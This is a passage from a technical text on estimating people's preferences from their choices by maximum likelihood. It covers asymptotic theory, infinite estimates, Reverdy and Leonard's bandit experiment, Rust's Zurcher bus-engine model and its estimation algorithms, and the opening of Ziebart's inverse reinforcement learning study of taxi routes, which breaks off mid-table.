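Let θ* be the true parameters. As the number of choices n grows, the average log-likelihood per choice at each θ converges to its expected value. This expected value is lower at θ than at θ* by the KL divergence between the choice distributions under θ* and θ. Identification ensures that this divergence is positive whenever θ differs from θ*, so θ* is the only maximizer.

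On an unbounded range this is not quite enough, because the log-likelihood might rise again far from θ*. Concavity rules that out. With enough data, the average log-likelihood is lower everywhere on a small sphere around θ* than at θ* itself, and a concave function that has fallen on the way out to the sphere keeps falling beyond it. The maximum is therefore inside the sphere, however small the sphere is. Newey and McFadden (1994) prove the general theorem in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*. If θ* lies in the interior of a convex set of parameters, and the average log-likelihood is concave and converges at each θ to a function with a unique maximum at θ*, then a maximum likelihood estimate exists with probability approaching 1 and converges to θ*.

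A second theorem gives the size of the remaining error. Near θ* the log-likelihood is almost quadratic, so the distance from θ* to the estimate θ̂ is roughly the gradient at θ* divided by the curvature. The gradient at θ* is a sum of n terms, each with mean zero, because the true model predicts the chosen features correctly on average. Let J be the covariance matrix of the features under the true choice probabilities, averaged over choices. Each term of the gradient has covariance J on average, and the curvature is about nJ. For large n this gives

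θ̂ ≈ Normal(θ*, J⁻¹/n)

The standard error of each parameter's estimate, which is the typical size of its error, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In practice, the observer uses the curvature at the estimate in place of nJ.

Newey and McFadden's version of this theorem requires the log-likelihood to be smooth, J to be invertible, and θ* to lie inside the allowed range, not on its edge. They give the example of a normal distribution whose mean can't be negative. If the true mean is 0, the estimate is exactly 0 half the time, so its distribution never becomes normal. The same could happen to an observer who assumes nobody dislikes floor space and then meets a tenant who is indifferent to it.

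The theorem also assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution. Choices in a bandit problem don't meet this assumption, because how a participant values a square at click 40 depends on the previous 39 clicks and their rewards. As in the maze, the theorem's conclusion may still hold. Each term of the gradient still has mean zero given the past, and similar theorems hold for dependent data if information keeps accumulating at a steady enough rate.

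The information in a record of choices doesn't always grow without limit as the record gets longer. In one of Reverdy and Leonard's examples, a person's choices become more reliable with practice, with a temperature (1/β) of ν/log t at choice t. Suppose this person knows the values of two options, which differ by 1, and ν is 0.5. They take the worse option with probability 1/(1 + t²), so mistakes soon become very rare. The total information about 1/ν in an endless record is then only about 1.9, roughly what the observer would get from ten choices in the example below. If ν is 1 or more, mistakes stay common enough for the information to grow without limit.

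### Seventy-three choices out of a hundred

Suppose a person chooses 100 times between two options that differ by 1 in a single feature, and takes the better one 73 times. Writing p for the probability of the better option, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the log-likelihood is

log L(θ) = 73 log p + 27 log(1 − p)

The gradient is 73 − 100p, which is zero when p = 0.73, so the estimate is θ̂ = ln(73/27) = 0.99. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature to find each step, starts at 0 and reaches 0.92 after one step and 0.99 after two.

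The curvature at the estimate is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, so the standard error is 1/√19.7 = 0.23, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44. Halving the standard error would take 400 choices.

An observer who can decide what to offer may estimate θ more precisely. If the true θ is 1 and the options differ by d, each choice contributes d² p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is now 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This contribution is 0.20 at d = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.44 at d = 2.4, where the person takes the better option 92% of the time. It is only 0.0025 at d = 0.1, because the person is almost guessing, and 0.0045 at d = 10, because almost anyone would choose the same way. All of these values of d satisfy the condition for strict concavity, but reaching the same precision takes about 175 times as many choices at d = 0.1 as at d = 2.4.

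### Short records and infinite estimates

If the person takes the better option ten times out of ten, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, as it was for Squirrel's five discs from the box with few discs. The log-likelihood is strictly concave here too, so strict concavity doesn't guarantee that a finite maximum exists.

With a standard normal prior, the MAP estimate solves 10(1 − p) = θ, which gives about 1.63. The answer depends heavily on the prior, however. Statisticians sometimes use the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the information in one choice and here amounts to adding half a choice to each option's count. It gives ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04. With more choices, the estimates come together:

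| Times the better option was chosen | Maximum likelihood | MAP, standard normal prior | MAP, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 3.04 |
| 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 730 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a true θ of 1, ten choices in a row are all correct about 4% of the time, and 100 in a row almost never are. An infinite estimate is possible at any fixed number of choices, so the consistency theorem guarantees a finite estimate only with probability approaching 1 as the number of choices grows. For the same reason, the estimator has no finite mean, even though it is consistent.

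Finite estimates also tend to be too high when the record is short. If a person takes the better option nine times out of ten instead of seven, the estimate rises by 1.35, from 0.85 to 2.20. If they take it five times instead of seven, it falls by only 0.85, so lucky and unlucky runs of the same size don't cancel out. Reverdy and Leonard found this upward bias in their simulations. They explained that people with a positive θ usually take the better option, so a short record tends to make them look more consistent than they are. In the two-option example with 100 choices, the bias is only about 0.01, compared with a standard error of 0.23.

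With several features, the estimate is infinite if some weighting of them ranks the chosen option at least as high as every alternative in every choice, and strictly higher at least once. For example, if a tenant always took the flat nearest the station, the estimated weight on distance would be infinite, however much the flats varied in other ways. Statisticians call such data separated. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that, for choices between two outcomes, the estimate is finite exactly when the data are not separated. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) builds on this result.

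Collecting more data may not produce a finite estimate if the observer keeps adding parameters. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies yes-or-no outcomes with normally distributed features, letting the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of observations. Below a critical ratio of parameters to observations, a finite estimate almost certainly exists, and above it one almost certainly doesn't. If the choices are coin flips, the critical ratio is one parameter for every two choices. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes the threshold as a curve that depends only on this ratio and on how strongly the features affect the outcome. A predictable person's yes and no choices are easier to separate by their features, so an observer can estimate fewer parameters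 from the same number of choices.

### The posterior in large samples

The bottom row of the table illustrates the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For large n, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance J⁻¹/n:

P(θ | D) ≈ Normal(θ̂, J⁻¹/n)

More precisely, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of θ values goes to zero as n grows. The limit doesn't depend on the prior, so observers with different priors end up with nearly the same posterior. A Bayesian's 95% interval also becomes nearly the same as the confidence interval from maximum likelihood.

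The log posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log prior. With n choices, the log-likelihood falls steeply within about 1/√n of its peak, and a smooth prior hardly changes over that range. In the two-option example with 73 choices out of 100, the normal prior contributes 1 to the curvature and the choices contribute about 20. In the same proportion, 1,000 choices would contribute about 200.

The standard version of the theorem has these conditions:

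- The model is correct for some θ*, which is not on the edge of the allowed range.
- The number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.
- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, although versions for dependent data exist.
- The log-likelihood is smooth near θ*, and J is invertible.
- The data can distinguish θ* from values far away from it.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ*.

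Several of these are easy to check for softmax choice with linear values. The log-likelihood is smooth everywhere, and the condition on the options makes J invertible. Because the log-likelihood is also concave, no value far from θ* fits as well as θ* does. Hjort and Pollard (1993) use this kind of concavity to treat maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimates with a single method.

If the tenant prefers small flats, a prior that gives no probability to negative weights on floor space fails the last condition, much as with the third exit in the maze. The theorem also doesn't help with short records. After ten correct choices out of ten, there is no finite estimate to centre the normal distribution on, although the posterior is still well defined.

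### How many choices are enough

Reverdy and Leonard tested the large-sample theory by simulating people whose θ they knew. In one test, θ was a single parameter and the simulated person chose among ten options. They drew the features at random from a standard normal distribution, simulated the choices 100 times for each number of observations, and estimated θ each time. The average estimate was too high with few observations but converged to the true value as the number grew. Beyond about 100 observations, the interval containing 95% of the estimates almost coincided with the one the theorem predicts. A test with three parameters gave similar results.

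The figure of 100 is specific to these simulations. Options with widely varying features are informative, as the calculation with d showed, and real choices may be less informative.

### When values are not linear in θ

To apply the method to the grid, Reverdy and Leonard needed a model of how people search. They used stochastic UCL ("upper credible limit"), from *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2013). In this model, a person starts out expecting the same reward μ₀ from every square, with uncertainty σ₀². They may believe that neighbouring squares give similar rewards, up to a distance set by a parameter λ. After each click, they update these beliefs by Bayes' rule. A square's value is its expected reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, which favours squares the person knows little about. The person then chooses a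 square by a softmax rule with temperature ν/log t.

These values are not linear in the unknown parameters, because σ₀² affects both how fast the person learns and the size of the bonus. Such nonlinearity is common. For example, if a person learns the values of options from experience at an unknown rate, the model is linear if the observer knows the values just before the latest reward, but not if the observer knows only the starting values.

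Reverdy and Leonard's solution was to guess values for μ₀ and σ₀² and replace the curved function by its tangent at that point. They treated λ as known. Writing Δμ for the difference between the true expectation and the guess, and Δδ for the corresponding difference in δ, the variance of a single reward divided by σ₀², the approximation is

value × (log t)/ν ≈ θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃

with θ₁ = 1/ν, θ₂ = Δμ/ν and θ₃ = Δδ/ν. The observer can compute the features x from the past clicks and rewards, so this is again a softmax model with linear values. Suppose the guess for μ₀ is 150, the truth is 200 and ν is 4. Then θ₁ is 0.25 and θ₂ is 12.5, and the observer recovers the true expectation as 150 + 12.5/0.25 = 200.

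The consistency theorem does not fully cover this procedure, because it guarantees that the estimate converges only when the linear model generated the choices, and these choices came from the original, nonlinear model. If the guess is poor, the tangent is a poor approximation, and the estimate may settle on the wrong values no matter how long the record is. The original log-likelihood may also have several peaks, which the approximation hides.

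The procedure worked in simulations when the guess was reasonable. Reverdy and Leonard simulated a searcher with μ₀ = 200 and σ₀² = 1, and linearised around two guesses, μ₀ = 150 with σ₀² = 2 and μ₀ = 250 with σ₀² = 0.5. In both cases the estimates converged to the true values within 100 choices, and the 95% intervals contained them after 30. When the observer has no good guess, Reverdy and Leonard suggest trying two and, if the estimates differ, keeping the one with the higher likelihood.

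The method failed on a different simulated searcher, even with a close guess. This searcher was very uncertain about every square (σ₀² = 1,000) and treated neighbouring squares as unrelated. It spent most of its first 100 choices trying squares at random. For two of the three parameters, the confidence intervals were many orders of magnitude wider than the parameters. The untried squares did not meet the earlier condition on the options because their features were the same to this searcher, so a choice among them carried almost no information about θ.

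### What the participants' choices revealed

The experiment had 417 participants, of whom 326 did a standard version of the task that the model could describe. The average rewards formed one of two landscapes. Landscape A had a single peak, which a person could find by moving towards higher rewards. Landscape B had two peaks, one higher than the other. Reverdy and Leonard classed 70 of the 326 (21%) as high performers, based on how slowly their losses relative to the best square grew over time. They estimated the parameters separately for each combination of performance level and landscape, assuming that everyone in a group shared the same θ.

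The table gives the estimates Reverdy and Leonard report. The last row converts their average log-likelihoods into a typical probability that the fitted model assigned to the square a person chose. Random guessing among 100 squares would give 1%.

| | Low, landscape A | Low, landscape B | High, landscape A | High, landscape B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 103 | 53 | 17 |
| Decision noise ν | 2.78 | 3.97 | 25.5 | 29.5 |
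| Expected reward μ₀ | 15.5 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 6.08 |
| Uncertainty σ₀² | 4.54 | 5.42 | 332,000 | 335,000 |
| Probability of the chosen square | 2.3% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

Reverdy and Leonard conclude that high performers explored more because they were more uncertain about the rewards and had noisier choices. The estimates are weak evidence for this. For low performers on landscape A, the estimate of 1/ν was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 90, which is too imprecise to rule out the high performers' value of 0.04. The estimates of uncertainty about the rewards also partly reflect the starting guesses. The researchers linearised around σ₀² = 10 for low performers and 1,000,000 for high performers, and every estimate stayed within about a factor of three of its guess. A larger ν also need not mean more random behaviour, because greater uncertainty about the rewards makes the differences in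 value between squares larger too. The model predicted the high performers' choices about twice as well as the low performers'.

The comparison between landscapes is more reliable, because both groups of high performers had the same starting guess and much more precise estimates. Their parameters differed significantly between landscapes A and B, while those of the low performers did not. The linear approximation is still a concern, because the estimated expectations of 25 and 6 points are far from the guess of 200.

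Reverdy and Leonard interpret the difference as high performers matching their strategy to the landscape. But each person did the standard task on only one landscape, so nobody's strategy could be compared across the two. People may have adapted to the landscape, or they may have arrived with different habits and performed well if those habits happened to suit it. Recording the same people on both landscapes would help distinguish these explanations.

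## Harold Zurcher's bus engines: maximum likelihood for someone who plans ahead

Replacing a bus engine costs money at once but brings benefits over years, so the decision is harder to interpret than that of the tenant in the last section, who could judge each flat by its own features. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, decided every month whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of Zurcher's records to infer how much he thought worn engines cost the company.

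Rust could not have fully answered this question from the company's accounts. Passengers lose patience with the service when a bus breaks down on the road, and Zurcher had to put his own value on that. Rust also had no data on breakdowns or routine maintenance costs, so he estimated the total cost, including the value of passengers' lost patience, from Zurcher's decisions.

The records gave each bus's monthly odometer reading and the date of every engine replacement from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to 8,156 monthly decisions about the 104 newest buses. Zurcher chose to replace the engine in only 60 of them. The 37 buses built in 1975, which Rust calls group 4, accounted for 4,292 of the decisions and 33 of the replacements.

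Zurcher replaced engines on buses built in 1979 at about 200,000 miles on average, some 57,600 miles earlier than on the 1975 buses. This is puzzling because replacing an engine cost about 25% more on the newer buses ($9,499 against $7,513).

### Mileage, costs and shocks

The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Zurcher can keep the engine or replace it, and the reward function is

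r(x, keep) = −0.001 θ₁ x

r(x, replace) = −RC

The preference parameters θ are RC, the cost of a replacement as Zurcher sees it, and θ₁, which determines how fast the monthly running cost rises with mileage. The factor of 0.001 only keeps θ₁ a convenient size. The running cost of a new engine is set to zero because choices depend only on differences in cost.

The 1975 buses stayed in the same mileage interval in 39% of months, moved up one interval in 60% and moved up two in 1%. If Zurcher replaces an engine, the mileage count restarts at zero.

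With mileage and costs alone, the best policy would be to keep every engine up to some fixed mileage and replace it beyond that. But Zurcher replaced engines on the 1975 buses at anything from 121,300 to 387,300 miles, so no fixed threshold fits. Rust therefore added a private shock to the value of each action. A bad shock to keeping the engine might be a failed component, and a bad shock to replacing it might be a full workshop. The shocks have the Gumbel distribution with β = 1, so the probability of replacement follows the softmax rule:

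P(replace | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(x, keep) − Q(x, replace)))

The model also assumes that, given the mileage, last month's shock doesn't help to predict this month's. Rust tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict the current one. He found no strong evidence that it did for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he did for the newer ones (p = 0.004). One possible reason is that the newer buses differed from each other in lasting ways that the model left out.

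### The nested fixed point algorithm

To calculate the likelihood of a given RC and θ₁, the observer has to know how someone with those costs would plan. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm solves this planning problem afresh for every candidate θ:

1. Choose trial values of RC and θ₁.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the value of each mileage interval. This is the inner loop.
3. Use these values to calculate the probability of each recorded decision, and multiply the probabilities together.
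4. Change RC and θ₁ in the direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 2. This is the outer loop, which stops when no change helps.

Writing pⱼ for the probability that a bus moves up j intervals in a month, the equation in step 2 is

V(x) = log[ exp(−0.001 θ₁ x + γ Σ pⱼ V(x + j)) + exp(−RC + γ Σ pⱼ V(j)) ]

The unknown V appears on both sides of the 90 equations, one for each interval, so the solution is a fixed point. If the observer puts any guess for V into the right-hand side, the result is closer to the solution, because its largest error is at most γ times that of the guess. There is therefore exactly one solution, and repeating the substitution always converges to it.

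But at γ = 0.9999, the value Rust used, cutting the error to a tenth can take 23,000 repetitions. Rust used a version of Newton's method that needed only two steps. These took about a minute on an IBM PC, and a full evaluation of the likelihood and its slope took about four minutes.

The observer can estimate the mileage probabilities pⱼ separately, because they don't depend on Zurcher's costs. Rust did this first, then estimated RC and θ₁, and finally estimated all the parameters together, which hardly changed the results.

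Rust had also proved that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent and approximately normal in large samples, whether the observer adds more people or follows one person for longer. But the proof applies to the highest point of the likelihood, and when the person plans ahead, an optimiser can stop at a lower peak.

In 2012, Su and Judd proposed a different way to compute the same estimate. The optimiser treats the values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint, so it doesn't have to solve the equation exactly until the end. Su and Judd reported that this was much faster than the nested algorithm. Rawat and Rust reply that the comparison used a version of the nested algorithm that relied on slow repeated substitution, and that the two approaches take about the same time when the nested algorithm uses Newton's method.

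### Estimating the choice probabilities first

In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published a shortcut that avoids the inner loop. If Zurcher is already planning well, his decisions show the results of his planning, so the observer can estimate how often he replaces engines at each mileage and work backwards. Economists call these frequencies conditional choice probabilities. Turning the softmax rule around gives

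log[ P(keep | x) / P(replace | x) ] = Q(x, keep) − Q(x, replace)

The bus problem makes the next step especially simple. After a replacement the old mileage no longer matters, so Q(x, replace) is the same number at every x. The softmax rule also implies that V(x) = Q(x, replace) − log P(replace | x). The difference in value between two mileages is therefore a difference between two logs of replacement probabilities, and the equation becomes

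log odds of keeping = RC − 0.001 θ₁ x + γ Σ pⱼ log[ P(replace | j) / P(replace | x + j) ]

Once the observer has estimated the replacement probabilities and chosen γ, the last term is a known number. RC and θ₁ enter linearly, so the problem has the same form as the tenant's. The log-likelihood is concave, and the observer can maximize it without solving a planning problem.

Most problems have no action that wipes out the past like this. The observer then has to use the estimated choice probabilities to calculate the discounted total of each feature that the person can expect after each action. For Zurcher, these features would be replacements and miles of wear. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward function is linear in θ, this takes one system of linear equations per feature, plus one for the shocks, and the observer solves them only once.

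The shortcut's weakness is that it needs good estimates of the choice probabilities. Zurcher's 33 replacements on the 1975 buses were spread over a range of more than 50 mileage intervals, so in many intervals the observed replacement frequency is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Rust found that at high mileages the frequency could jump to 0 or 1 depending on a single bus. The observer can smooth the frequencies, but the remaining errors will carry over into the estimate of θ. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, warn that the resulting bias can be substantial.

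Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 how to reduce this problem by repeating the procedure. The observer estimates θ from the initial choice probabilities, uses that θ to calculate better choice probabilities, and then estimates θ again. The function maximised in each round is called a pseudo-likelihood because its choice probabilities come partly from the previous round.

Early errors matter little because the person is choosing well, and a small error in an optimal policy hardly changes its value, just as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes your height. In large samples, noise in the initial probabilities therefore doesn't affect the precision of θ. The inner loop of the nested algorithm always converges, but the rounds of the iterated method may not. If they do, they reach the estimate that the nested algorithm gives when it maximises the product of the action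 probabilities. Rawat and Rust rank the iterated method as faster than the nested algorithm and equally precise, and as slower than Hotz and Miller's method but more precise.

### What the engines cost

The table gives Rust's estimates for the 1975 buses, with standard errors in brackets. The first column assumes that Zurcher hardly discounted the future, and the second assumes that he ignored it. The dollar figures follow from the recorded replacement cost of $7,513.

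| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost RC | 10.075 (1.582) | 7.636 (0.720) |
| Running cost θ₁ | 2.293 (0.639) | 71.513 (13.778) |
| Dollars per unit of reward | $746 | $984 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $1.71 | $70.36 |
| Log-likelihood | −3304.155 | −3306.028 |

The estimates are in units of the shocks' scale, because we can't infer dollar amounts from behaviour alone. If 10.075 units correspond to $7,513, then one unit is worth $7,513 / 10.075, or about $746. Multiplying this by 0.001 × 2.293 gives $1.71, close to the $1.70 that Rust reports.

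For the newer buses, Rust's estimates were 11.727 for RC and 4.826 for θ₁. With the recorded replacement cost of $9,499, they imply that running costs rose by $3.91 per 5,000 miles. Rust gives $3.75, which doesn't follow from his table. On either figure, Zurcher thought that running costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses as on the older ones, which would explain why he replaced their engines sooner despite the higher price.

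The conversion assumes that the cost Zurcher had in mind was the invoiced amount. If he also counted the inconvenience of having a bus off the road, a unit is worth more than $746 and the running costs are proportionally higher.

Mileage explains only a small part of his month-to-month decisions. At 300,000 miles, an engine costs about $103 a month more to run than a new one, while the standard deviation of each shock is about $956. The estimates are fairly imprecise, as one would expect from 33 replacements. A 95% confidence interval for θ₁ is 1.04 to 3.55.

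A patient Zurcher might spend $7,513 to replace an engine that costs an extra $103 a month to run, because he also considers future costs. The log odds of keeping a new engine are 10.1. At 300,000 miles, this month's running cost lowers them by only 0.14, but the future term in the equation lowers them by about 6.6. The remaining log odds of 3.3 correspond to a replacement probability of about 3.5% a month. If Zurcher ignored the future (γ = 0), the same costs would give a probability of about 0.005%.

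### Did Zurcher look ahead?

A model without foresight can explain the same replacements only if running costs rise about 40 times as fast. An engine with 300,000 miles would then cost over $4,200 a month more to run than a new one. Rust considered this implausible, and Zurcher himself said maintenance costs increased very slowly with mileage.

The decisions themselves are much weaker evidence. The log-likelihoods in the table differ by 1.873, and twice that difference is the likelihood ratio statistic, 3.746. If Zurcher had ignored the future, a statistic at least this large would occur about 5% of the time by the usual approximation (p = 0.053). Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" the myopic model. His results were stronger for the newer buses (p = 0.029) and for all 104 buses together (p of about 0.0004). But the combined test assumes that Zurcher saw the same costs on every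 bus, an assumption that another of Rust's tests firmly rejected.

Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis of the 1975 buses with new software. The new program reproduced Rust's replacement probabilities almost exactly when given the same parameters. But when Ferrall converted the original odometer readings into intervals again, about ten monthly changes that Rust had recorded as one interval came out as zero. The estimates of RC and θ₁ stayed the same to three decimal places, though the standard errors were much smaller (0.494 and 0.120), a difference Ferrall doesn't explain. The log-likelihoods became −3308.467 and −3310.017, and the p-value rose from 0.053 to 0.078.

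At the conventional 5% level, neither analysis rejects the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future. But γ can't be negative, and a one-sided test that allows for this would roughly halve both p-values, to 0.026 and 0.039, so both analyses would then reject the hypothesis.

The records are 6.5 times as probable under the best-fitting patient model as under the best-fitting myopic one on Rust's figures, and 4.7 times on Ferrall's. These 4,292 decisions therefore provide about as much evidence as the observer in the maze gained from two steps towards exit A, which multiplied the odds by 5.4. A Bayesian would average each likelihood over a prior for RC and θ₁ instead of comparing the maxima, and a prior based on realistic maintenance bills would count heavily against the myopic model.

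The evidence is so weak because the two fitted models predict nearly the same behaviour at the mileages where most of the data lie:

| Miles since replacement | Monthly chance of replacement, γ = 0.9999 | Monthly chance of replacement, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 200,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 300,000 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 450,000 | 7% | 22% |

The models differ sharply only above 300,000 miles, and few engines got that far, so there are few decisions to test them against. Rust also showed Zurcher the curves from several fitted models and asked which best described what he did. He picked those that level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, as the patient model predicts.

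### Why patience is hard to infer

The result also depends on the assumption that running costs rise in proportion to mileage. Rust tried other forms of the cost function, and the table compares them for the 1975 buses, using the log-likelihood of the replacement decisions alone. The last column shows how many times more probable the decisions are under the patient model.

| Running cost as a function of mileage | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 | Ratio |
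|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −163.584 | −165.458 | 6.5 |
| Square root | −163.395 | −164.143 | 2.1 |
| Quadratic | −163.402 | −163.771 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | −162.885 | −162.988 | 1.1 |
| Any function | −138.556 | −138.556 | 1 |

Rust preferred the proportional and square-root forms. With the square root, which fits slightly better, the test of whether Zurcher looked ahead gives p = 0.22. The evidence that he did is much stronger under one other form in the paper, in which costs rise steeply as mileage approaches 450,000. The likelihood ratio there is over 5,000, but that form fits worse than the proportional one at both values of γ.

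As the cost function becomes more flexible, the evidence about γ disappears. If an unrestricted cost c(x) replaces 0.001 θ₁ x in the equation for the log odds, then for any value of γ, some c(x) makes the two sides equal at every mileage. Zurcher may replace old engines because they are expensive today or because they will be expensive for years, and the observer can't tell which from his replacement frequencies. The ratio of 6.5 therefore depends on the assumption of proportional costs as much as on the records.

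Even with that assumption, Rust could not estimate γ precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the likelihood, because a lower γ and a higher RC both postpone replacements. Someone with a monthly γ of 0.98 weighs a cost one year away at 78% of the same cost today, while someone with 0.9999 weighs it at 99.9%. Most of us would call the second person much more patient, but the two fit the records almost equally well.

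To learn the discount factor γ from behaviour, an observer needs something that changes the future without changing today's rewards. Suppose the company had announced that it would scrap ten of the buses in a year. Their running costs this month would be the same, but a patient Zurcher would stop putting new engines in them, while a myopic one would carry on. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that certain restrictions on the reward function identify γ if the person's beliefs about the future are accurate.

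The uncertainty about γ matters most when the observer wants to predict behavior under new conditions. Rust used both models to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace if their price changed. The predictions agree at the actual price because both models were fitted to replacements made at that price, but the myopic model predicts a much stronger response to a change. Engine prices had hardly varied, so Rust couldn't tell from the records which prediction was right.

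### When there are too many states to list

The inner loop is manageable in Zurcher's case because the model has only 90 states. If the observer described each bus by ten variables with 90 values each, the model would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ states. Several recent methods are meant for larger problems, or for reward functions too complicated to write as a weighted sum of known features.

Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that Hotz and Miller's shortcut loses most of its advantage when rewards are not linear in θ, because the observer then has to solve a new system of equations for every θ tried. They avoid this by using the expected discounted number of future visits to each state, which doesn't depend on θ once the observer has estimated the person's policy. The value of the policy is this number times the reward in each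 state, summed over states. The observer can therefore calculate the expected visits once and try any number of reward functions with little computation for each.

One such count gives only one weighted total of the values, but the likelihood depends on the value of every state. Oğuz and Bray therefore drop the likelihood. For each state, they take the gap between the log odds estimated from the data and the log odds that θ implies. They then use random weights to combine these gaps into slightly more totals than there are parameters, and choose the θ that makes the squared totals smallest. With a neural network as the reward function, this method cut the time between updates from hours to seconds. Starting the search from 1,000 points took only 7.7 times as long as starting it from one.

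Oğuz and Bray prove that the estimate is consistent and approximately normal in large samples. The main conditions are that the reward function is smooth in θ, that the true θ lies inside a bounded range, and that no two values of θ imply the same differences in value. The observer also has to know γ and the transition probabilities, and be able to list the states. The theorem is about the global minimum of the objective, which may have many local minima, so quick restarts are useful.

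Zeng and colleagues also use the likelihood, but their algorithm alternates between improving the policy by one step and adjusting θ by one step, instead of finishing the inner loop each time. They prove that it reaches a point where the likelihood is nearly flat, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² for a tolerance ε. In general this point may be only a local maximum, but if rewards are linear in θ, the algorithm approaches the maximum likelihood estimate. The observer must know the transition probabilities or have a simulator that produces new states.

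The transition probabilities are often unknown, and estimating them becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. In *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019, published in a journal in 2025), Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid needing them by using a technique from reinforcement learning. In Hotz and Miller's method, the discounted total of a feature equals its amount now plus γ times the expected total from the next state on. Adusumilli and Eckardt replace that expected total with the total from the next state and action in the records. This substitute is noisy for a single record, but the noise averages out over many records.

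Their main estimator assumes that rewards are linear in θ and that a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state can approximate the discounted totals. A further correction keeps errors in these approximations from having a first-order effect on the estimate of θ, so the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. The estimator doesn't need a transition model, but Rawat and Rust note that the nested algorithm makes better use of the data if the observer has a correct one with few parameters.

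*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) presents GLADIUS, a method that needs neither a transition model nor linear rewards. It trains one neural network to represent the soft Q-values and another to predict the value of the next state. It trains the first network to make the recorded actions probable and to satisfy the Bellman equation, in each state, for one action whose reward the observer already knows. Fitting the recorded actions determines only the differences between Q-values in a state, and the Bellman equation fixes their level. The reward for any action is then its Q-value minus γ times the predicted value of the next state.

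The second network is necessary because the squared error calculated from a single observed next state is too large on average. Even if a Q-value is exactly right on average, the next state will be better or worse than expected, so the squared error won't be zero. Averaged over many records, it equals the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. A program that minimised this sum would favour Q-values that make the future look more predictable than it is. The second network estimates the average value of the next state, which lets the program subtract the variance.

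Kang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true Q-values on the states the person actually visits. The error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The error from stopping the computation after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. They assume that the person chooses by the softmax rule with soft Q-values and that the networks can represent the true functions exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds a condition on how the networks' outputs respond to their weights, which prevents the training from getting stuck, and requires the size of the training steps to shrink at a suitable rate.

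The requirement that a reward be known is hard to meet. For Zurcher, the observer might use the replacement cost, but would have to know it in units of the shocks. Rust instead estimated it. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly even though the estimated rewards are wrong.

They also point out that methods without a transition model still assume something about beliefs. These methods use the recorded next states in place of the person's expectations, which works only if those expectations were accurate. If Zurcher had overestimated how often old engines failed, he would have replaced them early, and the observer would conclude that he minded breakdowns more than he really did.

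## Taxi drivers' routes: maximum likelihood over whole paths

Each month, Zurcher could either keep an engine or replace it. A taxi driver crossing a city has too many possible routes to list, and each turn changes which of them remain. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) estimated what drivers in Pittsburgh cared about by treating each whole route as a single choice.

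The data came from GPS recordings of 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The recordings were fitted to a map of over 300,000 road segments and divided into about 13,000 trips. About 30% of the trips were discarded as too short, too circular or too noisy. A fifth of the rest (about 1,850) were used to estimate θ, and the other 7,403 were kept for testing.

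The model's state is the road segment the driver is on, an action is a move onto the next segment, and the trip ends at a known destination. Each route has 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of times the driver goes straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. The reward for a route is θ · f, the sum of these features weighted by θ. All drivers share one θ, so it describes their average taste. In this section β and γ are both 1 unless stated otherwise.

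### Matching features

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed looking for a policy whose expected features equal the averages in the person's record. Since the expected reward is θ times the expected features, such a policy earns as much as the person does, whatever θ is. But many policies usually match the same averages. Suppose a driver makes ten trips between the same two places:

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Trips |
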